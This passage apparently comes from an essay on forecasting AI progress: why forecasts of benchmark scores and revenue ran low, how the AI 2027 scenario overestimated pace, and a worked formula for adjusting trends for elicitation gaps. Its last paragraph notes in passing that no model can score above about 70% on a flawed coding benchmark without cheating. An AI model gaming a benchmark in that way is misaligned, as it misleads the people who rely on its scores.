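Forecasters can also state in advance how much elicitation effort a forecast allows. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a forecast about whether AI could play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. The forecast ruled out special fine-tuning and allowed only a generic scaffold with no more guidance than an existing public one. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Without the limits on help,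 people could have argued over whether a custom-built game-playing program counted.

### Why forecasts of AI progress were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

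| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd attributes his own forecasting errors to causes other than poorly elicited scores. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that, on a steady exponential trend, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, rather than to 12%.

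Superforecasters also underestimated company revenue, which doesn't depend directly on how hard testers work on a benchmark. This is further evidence against elicitation as the main cause of their underestimates.

Extra effort may have contributed to the rise in FrontierMath scores. The best score rose by 54 points between the end of 2025 and September 2026. In AISI's tests, using ten times as many tokens raised scores by about 12 points, which would explain less than a quarter of that rise. This comparison is rough because AISI's test was small and used mostly older models. Measuring how much effort mattered would require running the 2025 models with the budgets and scaffolds of 2026.

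Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. One was *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario that predicted very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review by the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Adding a correction for hidden ability would have made the scenario less accurate.

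### When to shift a forecast, widen it or leave it alone

Forecasters should shift a forecast when they have measured the elicitation gap at both ends of the trend. If they know only a plausible range for the gap, they should widen the forecast instead. If the question is about scores obtained with the same effort as the past scores, they should not correct the trend.

Take the trend from the first table that rose from 10 to 55 in two years. Extending it by another year gives 77.5. Now suppose the forecaster wants the score at high effort and thinks the gap was 15 to 25 points at the start and 0 to 10 at the end. The corrected forecast is:

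77.5 + 1.5 × (gap at the end) − 0.5 × (gap at the start)

The gap at the end affects the forecast more because it changes both the current score and the slope. The corrected forecast ranges from 65 to 85, so the correction could lower the original forecast or raise it. If the forecaster had measured gaps of exactly 20 and 5 points, the corrected forecast would be 75.

A company has no reason to correct the trend for effort if it has tested every past model with its current scaffold and budget and wants to know how next year's model will do under the same conditions. The models may be able to do much more with greater effort, but that doesn't affect this forecast.

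Scores can stop rising because a benchmark is flawed, so a plateau is not enough reason to assume hidden ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If those tasks reject every correct solution, no model can score above about 70% without cheating. A forecaster who sees scores level off near 70% should look for a better benchmark instead of adding points to correct for weak elicitation.
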